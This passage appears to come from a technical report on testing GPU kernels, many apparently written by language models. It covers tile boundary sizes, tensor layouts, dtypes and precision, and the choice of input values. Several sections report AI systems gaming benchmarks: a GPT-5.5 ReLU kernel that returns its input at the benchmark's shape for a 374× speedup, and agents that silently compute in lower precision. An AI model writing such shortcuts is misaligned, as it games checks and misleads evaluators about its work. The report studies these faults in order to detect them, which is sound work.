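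Some odd sizes work better than others. A row of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1 leaves 24 spare lanes in a tile of 1,024, and S is about 1,718, so the relative error is 1.4%. The outputs are so small that the absolute error is at most about 0.00002, and the kernel again passes at a tolerance of 0.0001. A row of 1,025 numbers needs a tile of 2,048, which leaves 1,023 spare lanes and raises the relative error to about 37%. The kernel then fails at 0.0001 but still passes at 0.01. Very short rows are the most reliable choice because their outputs are large compared with the tolerance.

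### Evidence on ordinary and boundary shapes

Sarkar planted this softmax bug, among others, to measure which bugs different inputs catch. The first study used 24 small kernels: 15 correct ones and nine with one deliberate mistake each, modelled on errors that language models make when they rewrite an operation. All nine faulty kernels had passed a check at a single fixed shape. The fuzzer ran each kernel 30 times per dtype, with shapes from the mixed candidate lists, and compared the results with an fp64 reference. It rejected all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. Sarkar then added a correct and a faulty version of flash attention, a method that processes attention in blocks. Each of the 26 kernels received the same verdict on five types of GPU.

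The perfect score is weaker evidence about shapes than it seems. Five of the ten bugs give wrong answers at practically any shape. One of them omits the factor of 0.5 in GELU and so returns twice the correct value. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 would reject that on ordinary inputs, so the fixed-shape check that accepted it must have been weaker. The bugs are also easy to catch. When Li and colleagues re-ran the corpus with eleven testing strategies, each strategy caught all ten.

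The comparison of strategies is more informative. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, ran the 26 kernels eight times under each of seven strategies. Three of these differ only in their shapes. One uses ordinary sizes (128, 256 and 512), one uses boundary sizes (1, 3 and 7), and the default mixes both kinds. None of the three rejected a correct kernel in 128 runs. The number of runs in which they caught a faulty kernel can be split by type of bug:

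| Planted bugs | Runs | Ordinary sizes | Boundary sizes | Mixed default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five that almost any input exposes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Two softmax kernels with the wrong filler | 16 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Matrix multiplication, attention and flash attention | 24 | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| All ten | 80 | 51 (64%) | 62 (78%) | 57 (71%) |

Boundary sizes owe their entire lead to the two softmax kernels, which they caught in 100% and 62% of runs, compared with 0% for ordinary sizes. On the other eight bugs, ordinary sizes did slightly better. (Two strategies that added infinities and NaN caught more bugs, but they also rejected most correct kernels.)

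The 62% probably reflects both the shape and the values. If the kernel rounds the row length up to a power of two, a row of length 1 has no spare lane. In a row of three numbers drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, as in these runs, the largest exceeds 7 almost 40% of the time, and the error is then below 0.1%.

The percentages are for single runs, but a suite rejects a kernel if any run fails. By that measure, the boundary and mixed strategies both caught all ten faulty kernels within eight runs, while ordinary sizes missed at least the two softmax kernels. This is a strong reason to include some boundary sizes, but a weak reason to use them exclusively.

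#### Why small shapes can hide a bug

Tests with boundary sizes caught the attention bug in 25% of runs, compared with 50% for the mixed default. Attention computes a score for each key by multiplying D pairs of numbers from the query and the key and adding the products. It then divides each score by √D and applies softmax. The faulty kernel skips the division. With D = 64 and scores of 16 and 8, the correct kernel divides by 8 and gives the first key a weight of 0.73, while the faulty one gives it 0.9997. With D = 1, the divisor is 1, so both kernels give the same result.

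Sarkar doesn't explain the lower rate, but small sizes probably hide this bug. It has no effect when D = 1, or when there is only one key, which always receives a weight of 1 whether or not the kernel scales its score. With only a few keys and numbers between −10 and 10, the highest score usually leads by so much that softmax gives it nearly all the weight with or without the division. More keys make close scores more likely, and a larger D makes the missing divisor matter more. The first study lists this bug as failing from D = 8 upwards. Two of the eight boundary runs caught it anyway, so either 8 is not a strict threshold or those runs did not limit D to 7. The difference between 25% and 50% is also only two runs against four. If both strategies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 30% of the time.

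Other bugs appear only at large sizes, for clearer reasons. The faulty matrix multiplication overwrites its running total instead of adding to it, which is harmless when K = 1 because there is only one term. The faulty flash attention fails to rescale earlier results when a later block of keys contains a higher score. This has no effect if all the keys fit into one block, because there are no earlier results to rescale. Sarkar's totals imply that boundary sizes caught this bug in one of eight runs and the mixed default caught it in three. A candidate list should therefore include sizes that span several tiles and leave a remainder, such as 1,025, as well as very small sizes.

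Sarkar planted all the bugs and ran each kernel only eight times per strategy. The results show which mistakes a set of shapes can catch, but not how often language models make them. Du and colleagues also used planted faults, but in a larger sample. With KernelBench's fixed shapes and a tolerance of 0.01, they found that 22.9% of 1,735 faults in guards, block counts and leftover tiles went undetected, compared with 8.7% of 3,349 simple arithmetic faults.

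### Transposed, sliced, broadcast and offset tensors

Slicing or broadcasting a tensor, like transposing it, produces a view, which uses the same memory with a different shape, different strides or a different starting position. Take a matrix x with 3 rows and 4 columns that contains the numbers 0 to 11 in order, so that every number equals its position in memory. A kernel that assumes contiguous memory takes the starting address and the shape, ignores the strides, and reads one element after another:

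| View | Shape | Strides | Second row | What the kernel reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transposed: `x.T` | (4, 3) | (1, 4) | 1, 5, 9 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Sliced: `x[:, :3]` | (3, 3) | (4, 1) | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Every second column: `x[:, ::2]` | (3, 2) | (4, 2) | 4, 6 | 2, 3 |
| Broadcast: `x[0].expand(3, 4)` | (3, 4) | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Offset: `x[1:]` | (2, 4) | (4, 1) | 8, 9, 10, 11 | 8, 9, 10, 11 |

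Broadcasting repeats data by setting a stride to 0, so that every row starts at the same address. If the original data is a vector of four numbers with its own memory, a kernel that ignores the stride and assumes the rows are contiguous would read past the end of that memory.

The offset view gives the right answer here because its rows are still contiguous and PyTorch passes the address of its first element. It can fail in a kernel that loads four fp32 numbers at once and so needs 16-byte alignment. A vector that starts at the second element of another fp32 vector is only 4 bytes past an aligned address, and the load raises an error. A contiguity check doesn't catch this because the tensor is contiguous. A test suite should therefore include a view offset by one element as well as the non-contiguous views.

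A test with a transposed input can miss a kernel that ignores strides. Many elementwise kernels, which process each number separately, allocate their output with PyTorch's `empty_like`, which gives the output the same strides as a transposed input. A kernel that ignores strides then reads and writes memory in the same order, so its result is correct. A slice with gaps between its rows exposes the bug because the new output has no gaps. An operation on two tensors with different layouts, such as adding a matrix to a transposed one, also exposes it. Choosing the layout of each input separately is therefore worthwhile.

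If the caller supplies the output tensor, its layout matters too. *Racer* (Vu and Tan, 2026) describes a kernel in the flash-linear-attention library that always writes 4,096 results per block, even if the output has only 64 elements. The first 64 results are right, but the other 4,032 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Comparing outputs can't reveal this fault, even when the test uses a shape small enough to trigger it. One way to detect it is to pass an output that is a slice of a larger tensor filled with a known number, then check that the numbers around the slice are unchanged.

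### What a call to .contiguous() hides

The easiest way to support all layouts is to call PyTorch's `.contiguous()`, which copies a non-contiguous tensor into contiguous memory and returns an already contiguous tensor unchanged. *daVinci-kernel* (2026), which trains a language model to write kernels, includes an example where the task was to add a tensor to the output of a convolution and apply an activation function. Its model called `.contiguous()` on both tensors and treated them as long vectors. All eight of its attempts were correct, with a 1.24× speedup. Another model, Dr. Kernel, calculated positions from the strides of all five dimensions, and three of its eight attempts failed because of mismatched shapes.

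Copying non-contiguous inputs before the kernel runs adds memory traffic that a benchmark with contiguous inputs doesn't measure. The combined addition and activation reads two tensors and writes one. Copying both inputs first adds two reads and two writes, so the program moves seven tensors' worth of data instead of three. Since memory traffic limits the speed of such simple operations, the kernel could take more than twice as long. Repeating the benchmark with non-contiguous inputs, for both the kernel and the reference, shows the slowdown. A rise in peak memory use is another sign of a hidden copy.

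Copying can also give a wrong result. If an operation is supposed to modify its input, a kernel that works on a copy leaves the caller's tensor unchanged unless it copies the result back. A test needs a non-contiguous input, such as a non-contiguous slice, to catch this bug, because contiguous inputs aren't copied.

*CuTeGen* (2026), another kernel-writing system, gives its model a debugging checklist that allows two ways to handle non-contiguous inputs. The kernel can require contiguous inputs, or it can keep the fast code for contiguous tensors and add a slower version that uses the strides. The first option is easy to test, since every non-contiguous input should raise an error. The second creates two code paths, and each needs testing at the full set of boundary sizes.

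### How little testing has covered layouts

Sarkar's fuzzer generates tensors with different strides, but the program that passes them to the kernel first makes them contiguous. Sarkar acknowledges in both studies that they therefore did not test layouts. Other work does little to fill this gap. None of the twelve checks in Shah and Shrestha's program is specifically about strides.

Li and colleagues included one layout test among the 24 scored runs in their full suite. Among 609 kernels that the suite rejected, every recorded failure came from a test of values or dtypes. Many of these kernels probably never reached the layout test, because it came late in the sequence and testing normally stopped at a kernel's first failure, so the results don't show whether they handled strides correctly. Only nine of the study's 1,646 planted faults concerned broadcasting or layout. Four were unusable,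 the basic check caught three, and two remained unresolved.

The best evidence that layout faults reach users comes from human-maintained libraries. Vu and Tan's Racer, which compares a kernel with its reference algebraically instead of running both on sample numbers, found 82 bugs in 23 libraries. Vu and Tan classify 11 of them as depending on conditions that the libraries' tests had not varied, namely leftover data in memory, tensor layouts and parameter settings. They do not count layout bugs separately. None of these studies measures how often model-written kernels fail on non-contiguous inputs, so there is no good basis for assuming that such failures are rare.

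### Where test shapes can come from

Existing collections can supply many of the shapes, which reduces the work of writing a schema for every operation. BackendBench, the benchmark for PyTorch operators, can draw on several, including OpInfo and FACTO. OpInfo is part of PyTorch's test code and stores a generator of sample inputs for each operator. Its samples vary the optional arguments widely and include empty tensors, but most dimensions are small, typically 3, 5, 10 or 20. A kernel with tiles of 256 elements would often process each of these dimensions in one partial tile, so tests also need larger sizes. FACTO generates inputs from a written specification of the values each argument may take, much like Sarkar's schemas, and its coverage likewise depends on which sizes the specification and its settings produce.

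BackendBench can also test kernels with tensor shapes and layouts recorded from real models. PyTorch's *TorchBench* dataset contains operator calls from 155 models, with the shape and dtype of every tensor, its strides where needed, and the number of times each call occurred. It normally stores no tensor values, so the tester has to generate them. The benchmark also currently leaves out the dataset's very large synthetic tensors, which are the inputs most likely to expose an overflowing index.

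For FlashInfer-Bench, Xing and colleagues ran four language models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and recorded 2,474 inputs for 79 kernel definitions. They saved full tensors where the values affect speed or correctness. For the rest, they saved only the shapes and generated random values from a seed. *FastKernels* also generates values for recorded shapes, but it keeps index tensors consistent with the rest of the call, because random indices could point outside the data. For operations whose work depends on the values, such as routing tokens to experts, it also replays recorded inputs.

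Real inputs are often ragged, meaning that sequences of different lengths share one tensor. For example, three sequences of 1, 7 and 300 tokens might occupy 308 rows, with a second tensor holding their start and end positions as 0, 1, 8 and 308. The values in the second tensor determine the sequence lengths, so a test suite should also vary those values to cover edge-case lengths, such as an empty sequence or one that is a token longer than a tile.

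Recorded shapes are the right basis for measuring speed because they show what users run, but they are less suitable for finding faults. Model designers tend to choose dimensions such as 128, 2,048 and 4,096, which divide evenly into tiles, so the number of tokens may be the only recorded dimension that leaves a partial tile. Removing near-duplicate shapes can eliminate more of these cases. Xing and colleagues thin out their inputs along dimensions that affect speed, such as batch size. Batches of 256 and 257 may run at about the same speed and so look redundant, but only the second leaves a partial tile.

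Adding boundary sizes to a recorded set takes little time. In FlashInfer-Bench, testing one kernel on one input takes 1.36 seconds on average, and the kernel runs for about 0.025 seconds of that. At that rate, 20 additional shapes would take less than half a minute per kernel. Tensors large enough to overflow an index take longer, so a suite can include them only for kernels that have passed all the other tests.

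## Choosing data types and detecting lowered precision

A kernel that handles every shape and layout in fp32 may still reject fp16 tensors or return inaccurate results for them. It may also accept fp32 tensors but compute in a narrower format to save time. Running the kernel in several dtypes can reveal the first two problems. Detecting the third requires fp32 inputs for which the lost digits visibly change the output.

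### What each format keeps and loses

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction. More exponent bits give a format a wider range, and more fraction bits put its numbers closer together.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Whole numbers exact up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 16,777,216 |
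| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00098 | 2,048 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 2,048 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 256 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 0.125 | 16 |
| fp8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 0.25 | 8 |

TF32 is a calculation mode in which tensors stay in fp32 in memory, but the GPU's matrix-multiplication units (Tensor Cores) read only the first 10 fraction bits of each number.

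The gaps between representable numbers widen as the numbers grow, and NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations* warns that rounding errors can accumulate in networks whose values increase from layer to layer. Near 1,000, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 4 apart, so 1,001 rounds to 1,000. fp16 has a smaller range than bf16, so the square of 300, which is 90,000, overflows to infinity in fp16 but rounds to 90,112 in bf16. A kernel can therefore pass in one format and fail in the other, so a suite needs to test both if the contract lists both.

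Changing the dtype can also change the boundary sizes. A 16-byte load holds four fp32 elements or eight fp16 elements, so a row of 1,004 elements divides evenly into loads in fp32 but leaves four elements over in fp16.

Tests in 16-bit formats should not replace fp32 tests, because their looser tolerances hide ordinary mistakes. Among 60 single-operation KernelBench tasks, Agarwal and colleagues list four in bf16 but only two in fp32 whose correct values are so small that a kernel could pass without doing the computation. One of the bf16 tasks divides a tensor by its norm, and its largest correct output is 0.0068, below the bf16 tolerance of 0.01.

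### Exact matches for integers and Booleans

Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of additions can't change the total, and two correct kernels return identical numbers. Boolean operations don't round either, so PyTorch's `assert_close` sets the relative and absolute tolerances to zero by default for integer and boolean dtypes.

A tolerance can hide serious errors when a kernel returns an index. Suppose the largest element in a row is at position 5,040, but the kernel returns 5,000. With the absolute and relative tolerances both set to 0.01, the allowed error is about 50, so the wrong position passes.

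The test values should include large integers, because a kernel that converts int64 to fp32 internally is exact up to 16,777,216 but turns 16,777,217 into 16,777,216. The suite should also check the output's dtype. *Kernel Contracts* cites a pooling operation on Huawei's Ascend accelerator that returned positions as unsigned 8-bit integers, which cannot exceed 255, instead of the declared type.

An integer output can still depend on rounding if the kernel derives it from floating-point scores. For example, two correct kernels that return the position of the highest score may disagree when the top two scores are nearly equal. A tester can avoid this by using well-separated scores, or can check that the score at the returned position is within tolerance of the highest score.

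### When a missing dtype is a failure

Li and colleagues tested 838 published CUDA kernels, of which 548 passed a check with five random fp32 inputs. In broader tests, 362 of those 548 failed only with fp16 or bf16 inputs. Of these, 359 did not run on such inputs, although the reference did. The other three ran, but one returned the wrong dtype, one returned a value outside the tolerance, and one returned NaN in the wrong positions.

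Li and colleagues found no published promise that the kernels would support these formats. In one example, custom ReLU code for a small image-recognition network matched the reference on 48 fp32 inputs. With fp16 or bf16 inputs, a check for fp32 data raised an error before the custom code ran. The caller can then convert the tensor or use PyTorch's ReLU, and no wrong values reach the rest of the program.

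Whether such an error counts as a failure depends on the contract:

| Result on an fp16 input | The contract includes fp16 | The contract requires an error for anything except fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Fail | Pass |
| Accurate output | Pass | Fail, though harmless |
| Wrong output | Fail | Fail |

A contract may include fp16 by listing it, or by promising a drop-in replacement for a module that people run in fp16.

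A kernel that reads memory without checking the dtype is more dangerous than one that raises an error for unsupported dtypes. If it expects fp32 but receives fp16, it may read two neighbouring fp16 numbers as a single fp32 number, which turns a pair of ones into about 0.0078. It would also read past the end of the tensor, because fp16 data takes up half the space.

Counting every refusal as an error can obscure a study's other results. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues tried all 838 kernels in both 16-bit formats. Of the 1,676 combinations, 1,315 ended in a refusal and only seven gave matching results. Shah and Shrestha had the same problem with 213 CUDA kernels written only for fp32. All 213 failed at least one check, but only 43 failed a check unrelated to precision, and Shah and Shrestha reported 43 as the meaningful count.

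A suite should therefore record refusals separately and finish the tests in the kernel's main dtype first. The full suite of Li and colleagues tried many kinds of fp32 values before it changed the dtype. A lighter suite, which chose its tests from patterns in the source code, flagged the same kernels, but for 16 of them it recorded only an fp16 or bf16 failure where the full suite had found an fp32 failure. The suites used different tests as well as a different order, so the order may explain only part of this difference.

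### Arithmetic in a narrower format than the inputs

Converting fp32 data to fp16 reduces memory traffic and lets a kernel use Tensor Cores, which multiply 16-bit matrices much faster than ordinary GPU cores multiply fp32 ones. The kernel can convert the result back to fp32 before returning it, so checking the output's dtype won't reveal the lowered precision.

Lin and colleagues saw AI agents do this in SOL-ExecBench and tightened the numerical tolerances in response. According to *CuTeGen*, another kernel-writing system, CudaForge, lowered the precision in 24% of the cases where it reported a speedup, often by multiplying in fp16 or bf16 and keeping the running total in fp32.

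Random inputs and a loose tolerance are a poor way to detect lowered precision. At a tolerance of 0.01, KernelBench's check missed 78.6% of the precision faults that Du and colleagues planted.

For matrix multiplication, a better test needs no tolerance. The tester multiplies an fp32 matrix by a shuffled identity matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Every output is then one of the inputs multiplied by 1, plus zeros, so an ordinary fp32 kernel returns the original numbers exactly, in a new order. If the input contains 1.0004, a kernel that uses TF32, bf16 or fp16 returns 1. If it contains 100,000, a kernel that converts to fp16 returns infinity. (A few correct fp32 algorithms, such as Strassen's, add matrix entries before multiplying them and may round even here.)

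The value 100,000 is also useful for simpler operations. ReLU should return it unchanged, and no tolerance can excuse infinity.

### Running totals that stop growing

A sum or a matrix multiplication adds many numbers to a running total, also called an accumulator. If the accumulator is in fp16, it can get stuck:

```
total = 0                      # stored in fp16
repeat 4096 times:
    total = total + 1
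```

When a kernel sums 4,096 ones in an fp16 accumulator, the first 2,048 additions are exact. The next should give 2,049, but fp16 can represent only even integers between 2,048 and 4,096. Since 2,049 is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, the standard tie rule picks the one whose last fraction bit is 0, which is 2,048. Every later addition rounds the same way, so the kernel returns 2,048 instead of 4,096. The error comes from the accumulator, not the output format, because fp16 can represent 4,096 exactly. An fp32 accumulator with a single conversion at the end would give the right answer. A bf16 accumulator would stop at 256.

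Tests on short rows miss this fault. The sum of 1,000 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is about 500. Rounding errors go in both directions and typically leave the total less than 2 from the correct value, so the kernel passes at a relative tolerance of 0.01, which allows an error of about 5. With 8,192 such numbers, the total should be about 4,096 but stops growing at 2,048, and the kernel fails the test.

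Parallel code needs even longer rows to reveal fp16 accumulation. If 256 threads each add 16 of the 4,096 ones, every partial total is exact in fp16, and the kernel returns the correct sum of 4,096. A row of 1,048,576 elements gives each thread 4,096 additions, but the elements must be smaller than one because a sum of that many ones would exceed fp16's maximum. If every element is 1/1,024, the correct sum is 1,024, but each thread's total stops growing at 2 instead of reaching 4, so the kernel returns 512. Tensor Cores add several products at once, which also delays the point where a total stops growing.

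Large values can reveal an fp16 accumulator even in a short row. *Kernel Contracts* proposes inputs whose totals come close to overflowing the input format but are safe in the declared accumulator format. For example, a dot product could contain 300 × 300 in one tile, −300 × 300 in a later tile, and 1 × 5 between them. The correct result is 5. An fp16 accumulator can't hold 90,000, so it overflows and returns infinity or NaN. A bf16 accumulator has enough range, but bf16 values near 90,000 are 512 apart, so adding 5 changes nothing. It returns 0 if the kernel also rounds each product to bf16, and 112 if it doesn't.

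One matrix multiplication that Li and colleagues tested shows why these inputs must be in fp16. The kernel matched the reference on 32 fp32 inputs, but in fp16, 723,115 of its 12.6 million outputs were outside the tolerance, some by as much as 1.0. The code keeps its running total in the dtype of the inputs, so the fp16 run also accumulated in fp16. Li and colleagues consider this consistent with the error but did not establish it as the cause. The discrepancy no longer showed when they reduced the output to eight features per batch item, as a later layer of a network might.

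Shah and Shrestha's contract-grade verifier checks for this fault separately. It gives the kernel fp16 inputs and uses the size of the error to judge whether the kernel kept its running total in fp32. A kernel fails if its error exceeds 0.02. In their calibration, a kernel with an fp32 total passed at every length, while one with an fp16 total reached an error of 0.035 at 2,048 elements. In their audit of model-written kernels, 13.8% of those the check applied to failed (352 kernels). Some of those may have had a different fault, since the check infers the total's format from the error.

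### Building a reference for each format

The reference must start from the same numbers as the kernel. Suppose the test generator draws 10.03 and the kernel computes its exponential in bf16. The nearest bf16 number to 10.03 is 10, so the kernel receives 10, and the correct answer is e¹⁰, or about 22,026. A reference that uses the original 10.03 gives about 22,697, so a correct kernel would appear to be 3% off.

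The solution is to round the inputs once, pass the rounded numbers to both programs, and let the reference compute in higher precision:

```python
x16  = x.to(torch.float16)               # round the inputs once
got  = kernel(x16)
want = reference(x16.to(torch.float64))  # same numbers, precise arithmetic
want = want.to(torch.float16)            # round the answer once
```

Any weights need the same treatment. The conversion in the last line handles results that the output format cannot hold. If the precise answer is 70,000, the conversion produces infinity, which is the correct fp16 output.

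Shah and Shrestha follow this method for inputs and weights, using fp32 as the higher precision for 16-bit kernels. *Kernel Contracts* recommends an fp64 reference for fp32 kernels and an fp32 reference for fp8 kernels.

An fp32 reference can lose precision without warning. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) explains that TF32 is off by default for matrix multiplications but on for convolutions. A kernel that computes a convolution in full fp32 may therefore be more accurate than the reference and still appear wrong. Setting `torch.backends.cudnn.conv.fp32_precision = "ieee"` makes PyTorch use full fp32 for convolutions. The 16-bit versions of PyTorch's operations are also poor references. On some GPUs, PyTorch lets 16-bit matrix multiplications round intermediate totals to 16 bits, which can produce infinity even if the final result would fit.

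With fp8, the rounding step includes scale factors. To store 1,000 in E4M3, whose maximum is 448, a program might divide it by 4 and round 250 to the nearest available number, 256. The kernel receives 256 and the scale 4, so the reference should start from their product, 1,024. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues check kernels for tasks with fp8 or narrower formats against cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library, where it supports the operation, and against an fp32 reference otherwise.

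### When lower precision is allowed

Lower precision is often reasonable. According to PyTorch, most neural networks converge as well with TF32 as with fp32. Lin and colleagues allow a kernel to compute in a narrower format if its input and output dtypes match and its results meet tight tolerances. *Kernel Contracts* is stricter and forbids any accumulator below the declared precision. Lin and colleagues' rule is easier to apply because testers don't need to know how the kernel computes, but it protects users only on the kinds of values in the test suite. For example, a suite that contains only values between 0 and 1 can pass an fp16 shortcut that fails at 100,000.

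A contract can prevent disputes by naming the format at each stage. For a matrix multiplication that may use TF32, it could say:

```
inputs: fp32   products: TF32   running total: fp32   output: fp32
```

Under this contract, returning 1 for 1.0004 in the shuffled-identity test is correct. Returning infinity for 100,000 is still a fault, because TF32 has the same range as fp32. A running total that sticks at 2,048 is also a fault. Shah and Shrestha likewise require each kernel to meet only its declared precision.

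If a kernel is allowed to use TF32, the timing baseline needs to be allowed to use it too. TF32 can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times faster, so a kernel that uses it shows an inflated speedup over a PyTorch baseline that doesn't. On KernelBench's short sequences of operations, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.67 to 0.88 when the baseline could also use TF32, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. In bf16, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, the same model reached an average speedup of 1.63, so some of its kernels are faster for reasons other than precision. *CuTeGen* lists the share of kernels with lowered precision beside their speedups, which lets readers see how often the two coincide.

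The size of the error in a kernel declared as TF32 depends on the GPU. NVIDIA hardware rounds to the nearest value, while AMD's MI300 rounds down as it accumulates. According to PyTorch, the error on NVIDIA is roughly a half to a third of the MI300's for typical random inputs. A tolerance calibrated on NVIDIA hardware could therefore reject a correct TF32 kernel on the MI300.

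## Choosing input values

A kernel can pass tests at every shape and dtype and still be wrong for some input values. Many KernelBench tasks fill their tensors with `torch.rand`, which samples uniformly from [0, 1). Some common operations have no effect on these inputs and others can't fail, so a kernel can omit part of the computation and still match the reference exactly.

### What numbers between 0 and 1 cannot reveal

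If all test inputs are between 0 and 1, a kernel that omits ReLU still gives the right answer, because ReLU changes only negative numbers. A softmax kernel that doesn't subtract each row's largest value before exponentiating also works on these inputs, because no exponential exceeds 2.72. In fp32, however, exponentials overflow for inputs above about 88.7, so on a row that contains 100 this kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN.

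Du and colleagues point out that more draws can't close these gaps, because the gaps come from the distribution. Li and colleagues tested 838 published kernels and found failures in 177 with five random draws and in 179 with 32 draws. Suites of 32 tests found failures in 289 kernels when the values came from eight different distributions, and in 309 when they were boundary values, such as zeros and extreme magnitudes.

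A poor choice of values can also make a task trivial. METR removed KernelBench tasks such as ReLU(x − 2), which is zero for every input below 2, so a kernel that always returns zero would pass. Averages over long tensors cause a related problem. The mean square of a million standard normal numbers is always close to 1, so a kernel could just return 1. METR repaired some tasks of this kind by drawing the variance of the inputs at random, so the right answer changes from test to test.

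According to the Scaling Intelligence Lab, the optional generator in KernelBench v0.1 can draw inputs from normal, uniform (−1 to 1), Laplace, exponential and lognormal distributions. The last two never produce negative numbers, so if the generator picks one of the five at random for each test, there is a 1% chance that five tests will all miss a deleted ReLU. Only the lognormal distribution regularly produces numbers above 88.7, about one in every 275,000. That is often enough to expose the faulty softmax on the benchmark's rows of 393,216 elements, but a test on a small tensor would probably miss it.

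### The ReLU kernel that returned its input

GPT-5.5's shortcut for the ReLU task relied on this gap. The prompt includes the call that creates the inputs, `torch.rand(4096, 393216)`, so a model can see both the exact shape and the fact that no test value will be negative. In outline, the code is:

```python
if x.size(0) == 4096 and x.size(1) == 393216:
    return x                  # the benchmark's shape
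return fast_relu_cuda(x)      # a real ReLU kernel
```

A real ReLU on the benchmark's tensor has to read and write about 12.9 GB, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 GPU that Zhang and colleagues used. Returning the input takes almost no time, which explains the 374× speedup, the highest in their study.

Zhang and colleagues think this is deliberate, because the real kernel in the last line lets the code pass tests at other shapes. We can't tell from the code alone why the model wrote it that way. Either way, a test has to keep the shape and change the values. When Zhang and colleagues negated the inputs, the largest error was 1.0.

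### Four versions of each input

Zhang and colleagues built this remedy into KernelBench-Verified. Their hidden tests, which the model doesn't see when it writes the kernel, multiply the benchmark's own inputs by four factors:

| Factor | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the original test |
| 3 | Provoke overflow and larger rounding errors |
| 0.01 | Provoke underflow and division by tiny variances |
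| −1 | Expose shortcuts that need positive inputs |

The tests scale only floating-point tensors. Scaling leaves zeros unchanged, so sparse and triangular matrices keep their structure. A kernel that fails on any version of the inputs counts as incorrect. The benchmark still measures speed on the original inputs.

Negation caught the most failures for every model. Only about 30% of those failures also showed up with the factors 3 or 0.01, so the versions mostly catch different faults.

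One GPT-5.5 kernel had an error below 0.0001 on the original inputs but failed when they were multiplied by 3 (error 0.236) or by 0.01 (error 0.089). The kernel includes a group normalization, which subtracts the mean of a group of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. To save a pass over the data, it computes the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. When those two numbers are nearly equal, their difference is mostly rounding error.

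Adding a constant to every input tests for this fault more directly than scaling, which changes the mean and the spread together. For the values 9,999 and 10,001, the mean of the squares is 100,000,001. In fp32 this rounds to 100,000,000, so the kernel computes a variance of 0 instead of 1.

The factor 3 is also too small to catch a softmax without the subtraction, because the exponential of 3 is only about 20, so that kernel would pass all four versions.

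#### Inputs on which the reference breaks

Before testing any kernel, Zhang and colleagues run the reference on each combination of task and factor and drop those that raise an error or produce NaN or infinity. This removed two of 1,000 combinations. One was Problem 90 with a factor of 3, probably the Level 1 task that computes the running product of each row. A running product of random numbers between 0 and 3 grows by about 10% per element on average, so it exceeds the largest fp32 number after roughly 900 of the row's 32,768 elements.

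#### The effect on measured speedups

Zhang and colleagues changed both the timing baseline and the tests, but measured the two changes separately. They report speedups as a geometric mean, which for 100 tasks is the hundredth root of the product of the speedups.

| GPT-5.5's kernels | Baseline | Original tests | With hidden tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (single operations) | fp32 | 1.37 | 1.17 | −15% |
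| Level 2 (short sequences) | TF32 | 0.88 | 0.85 | −3% |

A single kernel can noticeably change such a mean. Replacing the ReLU kernel's 374 with 1 would lower a mean over 100 tasks by about 6%, more than a third of the drop at Level 1.

The same difference between levels appears in the task counts. In 26 of the 100 Level 1 tasks, at least one of the seven models wrote a kernel that passed the original test and failed a hidden one. This happened in 7 of the 100 tasks at Level 2 and 2 of the 50 at Level 3. A shortcut such as returning the input is easiest when the task is a single simple operation. Du and colleagues attribute slightly more than half of the suite's gain on planted faults to its tighter tolerance rather than the new input values.

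#### A fault that scaling cannot expose

Multiplying a whole tensor by one number leaves its pattern unchanged, so this test can miss faults that depend on the pattern. For example, the hinge loss averages max(0, 1 − p·t) over a matrix of predictions p, where each column has a target t of 1 or −1. Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, wrote a kernel that used the row's target instead of the column's. With independent random numbers, the correct and incorrect averages over a billion elements are almost the same, and the kernel passed all four versions with a speedup of 8.3×. Negating the inputs doesn't expose the fault either, because it flips the signs of both p and t and leaves their product unchanged.

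Setting the predictions to 1 in columns whose target is 1, and to 0 everywhere else, would expose the mistake. If half the targets are 1, the correct average is 0.5, but the kernel returns 1.0.

### Values to include and the faults they expose

For many of their planted faults, Du and colleagues recorded which inputs reveal them. Together with bugs from other studies, their list suggests the following values:

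| Values | Example | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| All negative | A row from −5 to −1 | A search for the maximum starts at 0 and returns 0 |
| All positive | A row from 1 to 5 | A search for the minimum starts at 0 and returns 0 |
| Zeros | A vector of zeros to normalize | The kernel divides by zero where the reference adds a small constant |
| Ties | The largest value appears twice | The kernel returns the last position instead of the first |
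| Exact thresholds | 0.5 for hardshrink | The code has `>=` where it needs `>` |
| Values beyond a cap | 2 for a function capped at 1 | The cap is missing |
| Very large | 100 for softmax | The exponential overflows |
| Very small | ±0.001 for a normalization | The stabilizing constant is missing or wrong |
| Subnormal | 5 × 10⁻³⁹ for 1/x | The kernel treats the tiniest numbers as zero |
| A single spike | Zeros with 1,000 at the end | A loop skips the last element |
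| Uneven tiles | Alternating tiles of high and low numbers | Threads don't wait for each other and read old values |
| Non-finite | One NaN at a known position | The kernel returns an ordinary number |

**Exact thresholds.** PyTorch's Hardshrink keeps numbers whose magnitude is greater than a threshold, 0.5 by default, and sets the rest to zero. Vu and Tan found that the version in attorch, a library of Triton kernels, also keeps numbers exactly at the threshold. A thousand draws from `torch.rand` have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of including 0.5, so the tester has to add it to the test inputs.

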